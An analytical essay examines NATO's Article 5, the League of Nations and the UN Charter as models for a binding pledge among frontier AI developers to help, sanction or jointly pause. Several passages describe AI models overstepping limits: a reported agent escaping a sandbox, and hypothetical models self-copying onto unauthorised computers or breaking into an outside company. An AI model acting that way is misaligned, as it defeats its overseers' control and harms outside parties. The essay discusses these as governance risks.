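# NATO's Article 5 as a model for a binding mutual-assistance pledge among frontier AI developers

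## What Article 5 says and how it has been used

Article 5 is the mutual-defence clause of the North Atlantic Treaty, which twelve European and North American countries signed in Washington on 4 April 1949. The treaty founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), which now has 32 members. They agree to treat an armed attack on any one of them as an attack on them all, and each must help the member under attack. They have invoked the clause once, after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001.

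A pledge modelled on Article 5 could bind frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It would oblige them to respond to a safety lapse, which is a developer's failure to keep a safeguard it has promised. Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and then, hurrying to match a rival, releases one without the test. That is a lapse even if nobody comes to harm, and the other developers would have to respond. No developers appear to have signed such a pledge, and no published proposal seems to set one out in quite this form.

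The pledge is meant to deter, which means preventing an act by convincing whoever is considering it that they would lose more than they gain. It could also backfire. Members might free-ride, enjoying the shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. Or the pledge might create moral hazard, where people take more risk because others will bear part of the loss, as when a cyclist with theft insurance stops using a good lock.

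### The text, element by element

The obligation starts with an "armed attack", which the treaty does not define. Crowther writes in *NATO's Response to Aggression*, an article published by the Washington think tank CEPA, that the usual test in international law is whether somebody has damaged or destroyed property, or injured or killed people. NATO's explainer, *Collective defence and Article 5* (2025), describes a case-by-case judgement. Purely domestic terrorism does not qualify, but allied leaders have declared at recent summits that attacks in space and significant cyber attacks may.

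The attack must also fall within a defined area. Article 6 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* covers the members' territory in Europe and North America, their islands in the North Atlantic north of the Tropic of Cancer, and their forces, ships and aircraft in and around that region. In December 1948 France and Britain wanted to include part of North Africa, while the United States and Canada wanted to leave Africa out, according to the *Report of the International Working Group to the Ambassadors’ Committee* (1948). According to Crowther, the United States was concerned that it might have to defend Europe's colonies. The final treaty covered French Algeria until Algeria became independent in 1962. An earlier negotiating paper, *Washington Exploratory Conversations on Security* (1948), states that a "line must be drawn somewhere", since even the combined forces of the negotiating countries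 could not support firm commitments to everyone who might want them.

The allies treat an armed attack on any of them inside the treaty area as an attack on them all. The legal basis is Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, which recognises a state's right to defend itself and to have others join in its defence. Article 5 gives members a duty to assist one another in that defence.

The treaty is less clear about how much each ally must do. Each must assist "forthwith", by taking "such action as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The word "it" leaves this judgement to each ally separately. Crowther concludes that a government could vote to invoke Article 5 and then offer only words. NATO reads the clause a little more strictly, with each ally free to choose its own means so long as its efforts are consistent with what is needed to restore the security of the North Atlantic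 area. But the treaty sets up no judge to apply that standard. The French negotiators had proposed sending disputes between members to the International Court of Justice, and the others declined. The working group also discussed a clause for expelling a member, found it hard to word and recommended leaving it out. An ally that does too little will anger the others, but the treaty prescribes no penalty.

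There is no set procedure for invoking the article either. According to NATO, the duty to help arises when an ally has suffered an armed attack and requests or consents to collective help. *NATO’s Article 5 Explained*, a 2026 guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, says all members must agree to invoke it, and Crowther writes that any member can veto it. These accounts are compatible if each ally has its own duty to help but a joint declaration needs everyone's agreement. In practice, one doubtful ally could block the declaration and leave willing allies to act on their own.

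Article 4 is a milder step that lets any ally call the others together to consult if it believes its security is under threat. In October 2012, after Syrian shelling killed civilians in Turkey, the Turkish government first sought to invoke Article 5, then settled for Article 4 and received Patriot air-defence missiles.

### The bargain of 1948–49

The United States would not have joined without this looseness. The European governments wanted a guarantee that it would automatically send its armed forces if one of them was attacked. But the US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and the Senate was unwilling to give up that power. In June 1948 the Senate had passed the Vandenberg Resolution, which favoured joining defence pacts but required that any military commitment follow "constitutional processes", according to *U.S. Attitude To Atlantic Pact* (1949), a February report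 in New Zealand's Northern Advocate.

The drafters had two recent treaties to work from, both quoted in Gorka (2006). The 1947 Rio Pact among American states obliged its members to "assist in meeting the attack". The 1948 Brussels Treaty obliged its Western European members to give a victim "all the military and other aid and assistance in their power". The drafters found the Rio wording too weak. They found the Brussels wording too demanding because a country like Iceland could offer a valuable location but could not reasonably be expected to fight.

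Their draft of 24 December 1948 was closer to the Brussels Treaty. Members would take "such military or other action" as "may be necessary". The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) for 5 February records Senator Arthur Vandenberg telling Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, that "may be necessary" left unclear who would decide what was necessary, and that this would worry Congress. Vandenberg wanted to strike out the phrase, along with "forthwith" and "military". Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, feared that the draft implied an automatic declaration of war.

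Nine days later, on 14 February, the argument broke out on the Senate floor. *Time* reported that Senator Forrest Donnell read out a newspaper story describing the pact as "a moral commitment to fight" and demanded to know whether this was true. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949) from the same day shows Senators Connally and Vandenberg insisting that the text create "no obligation, moral or otherwise, to go to war". Connally wanted to weaken "an attack on all" to a threat to the peace of all, but Vandenberg refused because the stronger phrase was already in the Rio treaty. To address their concern about obligation, Connally suggested inserting "as it may deem necessary".

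President Truman resisted weaker wording. Acheson (1949), in *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, noted on 17 February that Truman backed the draft with the words "including the use of armed force" and would accept a fallback only "after a stout fight". The final treaty kept that phrase and the word "forthwith". European governments could tell their publics that an attack on them counted as an attack on the United States and that the treaty named armed force as a possible answer, while senators could assure Americans that Congress would still decide. Article 11, under which each country carries out the treaty by its own constitutional processes, also supported the senators' position. The Senate approved the treaty by 82 votes to 13.

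The compromise weakened deterrence. In his inaugural address that January, Truman had said that the best deterrent to aggression was the certainty of immediate and effective countermeasures. A promise that lets each member choose its own response does not provide that certainty. The negotiators' paper of September 1948 points to another source of it, the American troops already in Western Europe, because an attack on them would bring the United States directly into the war. Through the Cold War the allies kept troops stationed across Europe and held large exercises together. Article 3 of the treaty supports this effort by committing members to maintain their capacity to resist attack. AI developers who borrowed only the wording of Article 5 would leave out much of what made it believable.

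### One invocation

The allies never invoked Article 5 during the Cold War. Its drafters had expected the United States to defend Europe against a Soviet invasion. The allies first invoked it after a terrorist group attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, and the European allies and Canada offered help.

Buckley (2006), who was NATO's assistant secretary general for defence planning and operations at the time of the attack, describes how officials worked out that evening whether the clause applied. One colleague asked whether the attack had been "armed", since an airliner is not ordinarily a weapon. Buckley's team decided that it had been, because the hijackers had used the aircraft as missiles. They also had to distinguish the attack from the domestic terrorism that several allies had lived with for decades, and did so by its scale and its direction from abroad. Nobody could yet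 prove the foreign direction, so they wrote into the draft that the allies would regard the attack as covered by Article 5 if investigators determined that it had come from abroad.

The next day, almost every delegation was ready to approve the draft. A small group first wanted legal reassurance that each ally would still decide for itself what was necessary, the same point that had concerned the senators in 1949. NATO's legal adviser confirmed that it would, though its action should suit the scale of the attack, its own means and the steps needed to restore security. The adviser also confirmed that joint action would need further consultation. The Council, where all the allies sit, then agreed unanimously, less than 24 hours after the attacks. It lifted the condition on 2 October, after American officials had briefed it on the investigation.

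Two days later the allies agreed on eight measures. These included sharing more intelligence, opening airspace and ports to American forces, guarding American facilities on their own soil, and replacing equipment that the United States needed elsewhere. At Washington's request, seven NATO radar aircraft helped patrol American skies until May 2002. Their 830 crew members came from 13 countries and flew more than 360 sorties. NATO ships patrolled the Mediterranean from October 2001 until 2016.

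The United States ran the war in Afghanistan outside NATO, although 14 of the 19 allies at the time contributed forces. Gorka gives several reasons, including American impatience with "targeting by committee" during the 1999 Kosovo campaign and doubts about what NATO could then do against terrorists in Central Asia. Within days of the attacks, Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, said at NATO headquarters that he had not come to ask for anything. Buckley thinks this was a mistake and insists that the allies did everything the United States asked and were ready to do more.

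So the promise held, in that help came when the victim wanted it. But it took three weeks to confirm that the attack had come from abroad, even though the world had watched it on television, and the Belfer Center warns that an aggressor could use such a delay to seize limited gains. The episode is also weak evidence of whether allies would keep the promise when helping is dangerous, because in 2001 the victim was the strongest member and no ally had to risk war with a nuclear power to assist it.

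That doubt has grown recently. On 8 July 2026, allied leaders reaffirmed an "ironclad commitment" to collective defence in NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026) and repeated that an attack on one is an attack on all. ICDS's *NATO After Ankara* (2026), an analysis from an Estonian think tank, reports that President Trump then dodged a direct question about whether the United States would help if allies were attacked. Before the summit, Trump had again threatened to take control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, another ally. Although the formula has hardly changed since 1949, how a potential attacker interprets it depends on what the attacker expects the members to do.

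### What the quiet years can prove

The Soviet Union did not attack a NATO member in the forty years of the Cold War, but that doesn't prove the pledge deterred it, because Moscow may never have planned an attack.

The decades without an invasion of Western Europe are weak evidence about whether the pledge deterred Moscow, as a hypothetical calculation shows. Suppose a historian starts with even odds that Moscow wanted to invade, and assumes the pledge had a 90 per cent chance of stopping an invasion that Moscow wanted. After decades without an invasion, the probability that Moscow had wanted one falls only from 50 per cent to about 47. The long peace does count against the idea that Moscow was eager to invade and the pledge was useless. But it barely helps to distinguish whether Moscow was deterred or uninterested, and for that a historian needs evidence about its intentions.

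Some of that evidence is as old as the treaty. The negotiators wrote in September 1948 that they had no evidence of a planned Soviet attack. They feared an incident or a miscalculation, and thought that firm measures "may well prove a deterrent". George Kennan, then the American ambassador in Moscow, argued in the US Foreign Service's *The Soviet Union and the Atlantic Pact* (1952) that the Soviet leaders had come out of the Second World War exhausted and hoped to gain Western Europe through local Communist parties, intimidation and subversion. He thought an invasion "was not likely", though Western military weakness might have invited one. If that is right, the allies aimed Article 5 at the less likely danger. Developers could make the same mistake by writing a pledge around the most dramatic kind of lapse.

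The archives that opened after 1989 complicate the question of whether Stalin planned to attack Western Europe, but they don't settle it. *Did NATO Win the Cold War?* (Mastny, 1999) describes two accounts of his meeting with Eastern European leaders in January 1951. The Czechoslovak defence minister later recalled Stalin calling for preparations to occupy Europe within three or four years. Notes that the Romanian armed forces minister wrote shortly after the meeting record Stalin urging a build-up to deter an American attack. Mastny adds that even the Romanian notes could be read as a call for an offensive when the time was right.

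Lunak (2001) finds that the evidence for those years better supports the defensive reading. Poland's 1951 war plan assumed a Western invasion and concentrated on resisting it on Polish soil. By 1964 the planning had turned offensive, and a Czechoslovak plan from that year had Warsaw Pact troops taking Lyon on the ninth day. Because that plan also assumed that the West would strike first, it shows how Moscow's allies meant to fight a war but isn't evidence that they meant to start one.

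Korea is the closest thing to a test of whether such a pledge deters attack. Acheson had publicly left the Korean peninsula outside the area the United States would defend, and in 1950 Stalin approved the North's invasion of the South. Lunak thinks that Stalin probably misread how Washington would react, and that the American intervention then made the promise to Europe more believable. This suggests that publicly defining which countries an ally will defend can protect those countries but expose others. But this is only one case, and Korea differed from Western Europe in many ways besides lacking a pledge. Lunak considers the debate over how far Western deterrence influenced the Soviets still inconclusive.

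A decade with no known incidents under a developers' pledge would be even harder to interpret, because a company can hide a skipped safety test more easily than a state can hide an invasion. Comparing many states with and without defence pacts is a better test of whether such promises deter than NATO's history alone.

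## Three promises that mutual assistance can mean

Defence pacts deal with attacks from outside, and Article 5 was written mostly with the Soviet Union in mind. Studying them therefore leaves a gap when it comes to safety lapses, which come from within the group. A developer that skips a test it promised to run has broken its word to the other members.

Scholars of international relations distinguish collective defence from collective security. Collective defence is a promise to help a member against an attacker from outside the group. Collective security is a promise by all members to act against any member that breaks the group's rules. Neighbours who agree to help when one of them is burgled have collective defence. If they also agree to fine any neighbour who blocks the fire lane, they have collective security too. The second promise is probably harder to keep, because the offender is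 one of the group and may be a friend.

A pledge to respond to a member's safety lapse is collective security. Its closest precedents are Article 16 of the Covenant of the League of Nations and Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter.

The line between the two is a little blurred in NATO's case, because Article 5 doesn't require the attacker to be an outsider. When President Trump threatened to seize Greenland, lawyers had to consider how the article would apply if one ally attacked another. Schmitt, in Just Security's *The North Atlantic Treaty and a U.S. Attack on Denmark*, concludes that the other allies would have a legal duty to assist Denmark if it asked. Diekjobst (2026), in *On the Applicability of Art. 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty*, agrees, but notes the odd implication that if an attack on one ally is an attack on all, the attacker is also a victim of its own attack.

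But even on this reading, the duty starts when an ally suffers an armed attack and asks for help. When a developer skips a safety test, no member of the group is harmed and none raises the alarm, so someone has to check whether the tests were done.

### The League and Italy

The Covenant of 1919 was much stricter than Article 5. Members promised to take their disputes to arbitration, a court or the League's Council before fighting. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of those promises was automatically deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others. The others undertook to cut off trade, finance and personal contact with it "immediately". The Council could only recommend military action, but no clause let members choose their own economic response. The other Council members could also expel the offender, whose vote did not count.

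The Covenant did not specify who would decide whether a breach had happened. In 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member would decide this for itself, and that sanctions could start gradually. American senators later wanted much the same freedom in the North Atlantic Treaty.

Italy tested the League of Nations' pledge of mutual assistance on 3 October 1935, when it invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member. Within four days the rest of the Council had found Italy in breach, and about fifty governments agreed. From 18 November they stopped lending Italy money, buying its goods, and selling it arms and some raw materials, such as rubber and tin. They did not ban sales of oil, which the Italian army needed most.

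Britain and France held back because they wanted Italy's support against Germany, they feared that an oil embargo would lead to war, and the United States, which had never joined the League, could have gone on selling oil anyway. Britain also kept the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December the press revealed that the British and French foreign ministers, Samuel Hoare and Pierre Laval, had drafted a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Public anger forced Hoare to resign. Italian troops took Addis Ababa in May 1936, and the League's members lifted the sanctions in July. In December 1937 Italy announced that it was leaving the League.

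The sanctions did hurt Italy, whose exports and gold reserves fell sharply. Hitler's interpreter, Paul Schmidt, later recalled Mussolini saying that an oil embargo would have forced Italy out of Ethiopia within a week. One man's memory of a dictator's remark is weak evidence, but it fits the view that sanctions were a sound method and the members applied them to the wrong goods.

The response to Italy failed even though everybody could see the invasion, the ruling came within days and Italy had no way to block it. The members best able to hurt Italy wanted something else from it. This is worrying for frontier AI developers because they have similar ties. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and supplied it with computing power, which is probably the industry's closest equivalent to oil. If Anthropic broke its commitments, a serious sanction would require Google to damage a company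 in which it holds a stake. Google would be tempted to condemn the breach but keep supplying the computing power.

Article 16 of the League Covenant anticipated that sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them. Members promised to support one another "in order to minimise the loss", and when the League sanctioned Italy in 1935, it asked them to buy more from countries that had lost Italian trade. Under Article 49 of the UN Charter, members similarly "join in affording mutual assistance" when they carry out the Security Council's measures. So in collective security, mutual assistance can mean that the countries enforcing a measure help one another. A developers' pledge could borrow this by having all members compensate a cloud provider for the revenue it loses when it cuts off an offender.

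### The United Nations and the veto

The UN Charter was meant to fix the League's main defects. Under Chapter VII, the Security Council decides whether a country has threatened or broken the peace. It can then order sanctions or, if those are inadequate, use force. Members must carry out its decisions. The Charter also required them to negotiate agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but they never concluded any.

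Unlike NATO, the United Nations has procedures for acting against a member. Under its Charter, the General Assembly can suspend a country that is under enforcement action and expel one that persistently violates the Charter's principles. In both cases the Security Council must recommend it first, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto the recommendation. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully, but it may vote on enforcement. Each of the five can therefore veto sanctions against itself, as well as its own expulsion.

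How well the system works depends on who has broken the rules. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed a trade embargo within four days. Iraq did not withdraw, but the Council then authorised force, and an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out by the end of February 1991. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it vetoed the Council's draft resolution the next day.

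Ukraine received an earlier promise, the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in return for giving up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Public International Law & Policy Group and White & Case's *Security Guarantees for Ukraine* (2026) describes the memorandum's assurances as ambiguous and not legally binding. If somebody attacked Ukraine, the signatories would consult within the Security Council. Russia, the signatory that broke the promise, could veto the Council's response.

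A group of frontier developers would have few members, most of them large, and nearly all would resemble the Security Council's five permanent members more than Iraq. A pledge that gives each member a veto would therefore work against almost none of them. The obvious remedy is the League's rule that the offender has no vote, although Italy's case shows that this rule doesn't make the others willing to act.

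### What NATO lacks

NATO has no such procedure. In December 1948, as Sari recounts in Just Security's *Can Turkey be Expelled from NATO?*, Canada proposed letting the Council suspend or expel a member, with a Communist takeover in mind, but the drafters left the clause out. The other governments did not want to raise the question of how the Council would vote, and Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, saw no advantage in having Britain's quarrels with the Americans or the French discussed in front of the Italians, Scandinavians and Portuguese.

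Dean Acheson gave the Senate another reason to leave out a clause for expelling members, which he said "indicates you are rather doubtful about them before you start". The Senate Foreign Relations Committee called such a clause unnecessary because the others would no longer have to assist a member that persistently violated the treaty's principles.

In 1974 Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, came close to open war. On 15 July Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, hoping to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded five days later and by mid-August held more than a third of the island. Cyprus was not a member of NATO, so the invasion did not trigger Article 5, and the alliance punished neither country. Greece withdrew its forces from NATO's military command in protest and did not return until 1980. The only serious sanction was an arms embargo on Turkey, which the US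 Congress imposed on its own in 1975. Turkey responded by closing American bases on its soil, and Congress lifted the embargo in 1978.

NATO could hardly have done more under its own rules. Saideman (2026) notes in *Greenland and NATO* that the alliance needs consensus to act, which keeps it from responding to a fight between members such as Greece and Turkey. He expected the United States to block any decision over Greenland in the same way.

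The Greenland dispute has since eased through bargaining. European governments held more military exercises on the island and gave it more money, while American, Danish and Greenlandic officials negotiated for months. Their three leaders signed an agreement in New York on 22 September 2026. The agreement lets the United States open new military sites in Greenland and gives it a say over sensitive foreign investment there (Percival, *Trump secures Greenland military deal*, 2026). Greenland remains under Danish sovereignty. Greenland's parliament approved the deal on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Denmark's parliament approved it on 19 November by 109 votes to none, which left only a formal notification to Washington before the deal takes effect (ABC News, *Danish lawmakers approve a security deal with Greenland and the US*, 2026).

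*Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (Amiri and Keaten, 2026) reports that Trump did not answer at the signing when reporters asked whether acquiring Greenland was now ruled out. The United States had threatened an ally, yet it faced no penalty under the treaty and ended up with more than it had before. Developers should expect a similar outcome if their pledge leaves disputes with the strongest member to negotiation.

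Having no such procedure also has an advantage, though. In April 2026 the Pentagon was reportedly considering ways to punish allies that had not supported the American and Israeli war on Iran, and one option was to suspend Spain. A NATO official replied that the treaty had no provision for suspension or expulsion, according to Kyiv Independent's *Trump cannot expel NATO members over Iran stance, alliance official says*. Spain had broken no NATO rule by refusing the use of its bases. If a suspension procedure existed, the most powerful member could try to use it in an unrelated dispute, and a dominant AI developer could try to do the same to a competitor.

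#### The fallback in general treaty law

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties supplies a default procedure for treaties that have none of their own. It applies after a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its object or purpose. Although the United States has not joined the convention, lawyers regard this rule as customary law that binds it.

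If the other parties all agree, they can then suspend or end the treaty, in whole or in part, either with the offender alone or among everybody. A country especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender without waiting for the rest. Any party other than the offender can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes everyone's position. Diekjobst thinks an American attack on Denmark would arguably meet that condition. Because the offender has no vote, Sari concludes in Just Security that the rest of NATO's Council could end a country's membership by unanimous decision, though the allies have never tried this.

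Article 60 mostly releases the other parties from what they owe the offender. Schmitt observes in Just Security that if the United States were attacking Denmark, ending the duty to assist the United States would be meaningless, although it would help rebut any claim that Washington could still block NATO from acting.

A developers' pledge would face the same difficulty. A company that skips a test because it finds the rules burdensome may welcome expulsion. Expulsion would penalize the company only if it lost something it valued, such as warnings about attackers or help in an emergency. Developers would also have to write their own terms for responding to a breach, because the Vienna Convention covers treaties between states.

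### Three pledges, four cases

"Mutual assistance" among developers could therefore mean three different promises. Each has its own trigger, meaning an event that obliges the other members to respond once someone has established that it happened.

In a defence pledge, developers promise to help a member that an outsider has attacked, for example by stealing its model or sabotaging its data centre. This is the true equivalent of Article 5. In a sanction pledge, they promise to penalise a member for a safety lapse. In an aid pledge, they promise to help contain an incident involving an AI model, whoever caused it.

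Only the sanction pledge is designed to penalise lapses. A defence pledge may discourage thieves, and an aid pledge limits damage that has already begun. The table below applies each pledge to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Defence pledge | Sanction pledge | Aid pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state steals a member's model | Applies | Applies if the member had neglected security it promised | Applies if the stolen copy could cause serious harm |
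| A member skips an agreed test | Does not apply | Applies | Does not apply unless an incident follows |
| A member's model breaks into an outside company | Does not apply | Applies if the member had dropped a promised safeguard | Applies |
| A member asks rivals for help with its own model | Does not apply | Applies if a lapse caused the trouble | Applies |

The theft looks most like an armed attack, but the other developers couldn't respond as NATO would. Companies have no armed forces, and breaking into a foreign government's computers in return would usually be a crime. The other developers could share the technical traces the intruders left, check their own systems for signs of the same intruders, and watch for products built on the stolen model. This would help, but it probably wouldn't deter a government that badly wanted the model.

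The skipped test is the clearest lapse, and neither a defence pledge nor an aid pledge would address it. Developers could pledge to treat an attack on one as an attack on all without changing the behaviour that first worried them.

The break-in reverses the roles in Article 5, because the attacker belongs to a member and the victim is an outsider whom members have not pledged to defend. Whether the developer deserves a sanction depends on what it had promised. It may have kept every safeguard it promised and still lost control of the model. Members who want to punish harm even when no promise was broken would need to write a different trigger.

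A developer might ask for help because its model had copied itself onto computers it was not supposed to use. Rivals could lend specialists or search their own systems for copies. But by asking, the developer reveals to competitors that something has gone badly wrong, and it may also give them evidence for a sanction against it.

### When one event calls for both punishment and help

Suppose a developer promised to keep its most capable model on isolated computers but moved it to an ordinary server to save time, and a foreign intelligence service then stole it. The other members would have to help the developer under the defence pledge because it was attacked, and penalise it under the sanction pledge because it broke its promise.

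The developer is the first to know about a theft and can choose whether to report it. Suppose a sanction would cost it $100 million, the others' help is worth $50 million to it, and they have a 30 per cent chance of finding out anyway. Reporting leaves it $50 million worse off, while staying quiet costs it $30 million on average. It therefore stays quiet, and the others lose the chance to look for the stolen model.

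The members could offer a lower penalty to anyone who reports promptly. With these figures, any penalty below $80 million makes reporting the better choice. But if they cut the penalty to $50 million, the help cancels it out, and the careless developer pays nothing on balance for breaking its promise. With a penalty of $75 million, the developer would still report, but at a net cost of $25 million, close to the $30 million it expected to lose by hiding the theft. The members would do best to offer the smallest discount that still gets developers to report, although in practice they would be guessing at all of these numbers.

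Copying the precedents word for word would make this conflict worse. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant banned all dealings with the offender. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter bars members from assisting any state against which the UN is taking enforcement action. Under such a rule, developers who had sanctioned a rival could not help it regain control of its model, even if the model was putting all of them at risk.

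The Security Council faced a similar problem with sanctions that hindered relief work, and in 2022 it exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes. Developers could likewise stop selling a sanctioned company computing power for its products while still helping it contain an incident. They could also help first and assign blame later, much as NATO declared its support in 2001 before anybody had proved where the attack came from. Even with an exemption for emergencies, promised help might still make developers less careful.

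### Rivals with a common enemy

All of this assumes that fierce competitors would sign such a pledge. *The Coalition* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a reason they might. MIRI is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until somebody can build it safely. It has drafted an international agreement to do this, probably led by the United States and China, and compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition.

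MIRI's examples are enemies who joined forces against a greater threat. Athens and Sparta suspended their rivalry to fight Persia. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. China's Nationalists and Communists paused their civil war to resist Japan. MIRI argues that if governments come to see superintelligence as a comparable danger, they will have to set old grievances aside.

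MIRI distinguishes such coalitions, which form to defeat a threat, from NATO, which exists to deter one. It doubts that deterrence would keep everyone from building superintelligence, because some companies or governments may want the wealth and power so much that no threat would stop them. Its agreement would instead make it impossible for anyone to build the technology by unsafe methods. A sanction pledge is more modest. It lets members keep building and relies on them to care about the penalty, which MIRI doubts the most determined developers would do.

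MIRI admits that its analogy is imperfect. People could object that the threat is unclear, not external, or impossible to defeat. MIRI expects the danger to become clearer, and it suggests picturing a data centre full of artificial geniuses as a hostile foreign country. It also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, which suits its plan to buy time for research and then lift the halt.

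The lack of an outside enemy is the most serious of these weaknesses for a pledge among developers. Athens and Sparta united against Persia, but the developers would be uniting against a danger that comes from their own work, and each would have reason to think that its own models were the safe ones. This shared danger gives them a better motive for an aid pledge than for a sanction pledge, because a runaway model could harm them all, while a sanction pledge would require them to treat a fellow developer as the enemy.

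MIRI's list also includes only coalitions that formed. In the summer of 1939, Britain, France and the Soviet Union all had reason to fear Germany, but they negotiated for months without reaching an agreement, and in August Stalin signed a pact with Hitler. Even the Chinese alliance was less stable than its inclusion suggests. In January 1941, while Japan still occupied much of the country, Nationalist troops attacked an allied Communist army.

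## What frontier developers have promised one another so far

Frontier developers have made some promises about how they would treat one another, though none as firm as a military pact. OpenAI made the earliest in 2018, and half a dozen more offers and proposals followed in 2026. None obliges a developer to penalise a rival for a safety lapse, but a few require a developer to respond to something a rival does. These few are probably the best guide to what the companies might sign.

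### OpenAI's promise to stand aside

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a small non-profit laboratory. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and it defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions. So it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project.

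The Charter gives one example of a trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. It names no one to judge the rival's chances or values, and sets no penalty if OpenAI keeps competing.

Suppose Anthropic announced that it expected to build AGI within 18 months. OpenAI could excuse itself from its pledge by replying that the odds were only 40 per cent, that Anthropic was not careful enough, or that OpenAI would get there first. Nobody could overrule OpenAI, even though its whole business would be at stake. In 2001, NATO's allies at least had to agree among themselves that an armed attack had happened.

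The trigger is also a rival's care and success rather than a lapse. This makes some sense as a way to stop racing. If the runners-up joined the winner and shared in its success, companies would lose less by coming second and have less reason to skip tests. But several companies would have to make the promise for this to work, and no other developer appears to have done so.

It is unclear whether the promise still stands. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have objected, obtained concessions before it did so. One condition, according to Delaware News (2025), was that the new company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group that campaigned against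 the original restructuring plan, concludes that OpenAI recommitted to standing aside by accepting this condition. But the group adds that the promise would legally bind the company only if OpenAI wrote it into its certificate of incorporation, which it has not done. The attorneys general can still enforce their agreements with OpenAI, though suing a company for failing to help a competitor would be unusual.

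OpenAI has also stopped drawing attention to the promise. It published new principles in April 2026, and Desmarais (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in them in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. OpenAI now expects to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before it proceeds. In a June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) named the new principles as its guide. The Charter was still on its website that month, so the promise still formally stands, but a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

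### Sharing warnings

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety research, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to exploit them, and capabilities that could be dangerous.

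Suppose one member finds a prompt that tricks its model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The same prompt may well work on other companies' models, so the member warns them and they all fix the problem. The member gives up very little and can expect similar warnings in return.

Developers have less incentive to share information that embarrasses them. A developer that has released a model without a promised test has a strong reason to keep quiet, and the Forum has announced no penalty for doing so. The agreement is therefore useful against outsiders, like a modest defence pledge, but it will seldom lead members to disclose their own lapses.

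Cooperation seems to have grown closer in 2026. In September, OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). OpenAI's head of policy, Chris Lehane, said that the top companies were working together to "prioritize safety", a commitment too vague to hold any of them to.

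### Coordinated pausing

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a much more demanding response, in which all developers would stop work if one of them discovered a dangerous capability.

Developers would test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons. A model would fail if it were too good at any of these. Its developer would then stop training it, stop developing and releasing similar models, restrict access to similar ones already in use, and hold back related research. The developer would also notify the others directly, publicly or through a third party, and they would pause their own similar work. During the pause, the developer would isolate the model, work out why it failed and try to make it safer. Work would resume only when the models met agreed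 safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett discuss four versions, which differ mainly in what would hold developers to the scheme:

- **Voluntary pausing** relies on public pressure.
- **A pausing agreement** commits the participating developers to pause under set conditions. If the agreement is a binding contract, a developer that breaks it could be liable to the others.
- **A mutual auditor** tests the models of several developers, who all agree to pause if any model fails. The audit contracts would give the auditor the right to notify everyone.
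- **A legal requirement** makes testing and pausing compulsory, probably with fines for developers that refuse.

The pausing agreement resembles Article 5 most closely, because one event obliges every member to act. It is stricter in one respect, since members must pause, while Article 5 lets each ally take whatever action it thinks necessary. But the scheme does not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar another developer's model must be before that developer has to pause too. The paper acknowledges both of these large gaps. A company with a profitable model would have a strong incentive to argue that its model was nothing like the one that triggered the pause. The paper also describes antitrust law as a serious obstacle.

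A developer that makes a dangerous discovery must stop work, even if it has kept its promises by testing honestly and reporting the result. A developer can avoid this duty by skipping the tests. Alaga and Schuett expect some to do this, because testing takes time and companies want to release models quickly. They suggest whistleblower programmes, or giving an outside body the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings.

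*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep it away from other systems. OpenAI said it paused "at a real competitive cost", and no other developer was obliged to pause with it. An agreement to pause after failed tests could also cover escapes. Under such an agreement, Anthropic, Google and the other developers would have had to stop similar work, and the pause would have put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage.

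### Release clauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a safety policy that describes what the company will do before it builds or releases a dangerous model. These policies are promises to the public more than to rivals, but both companies have qualified them because of what rivals might do. A release clause lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival has gone ahead without them.

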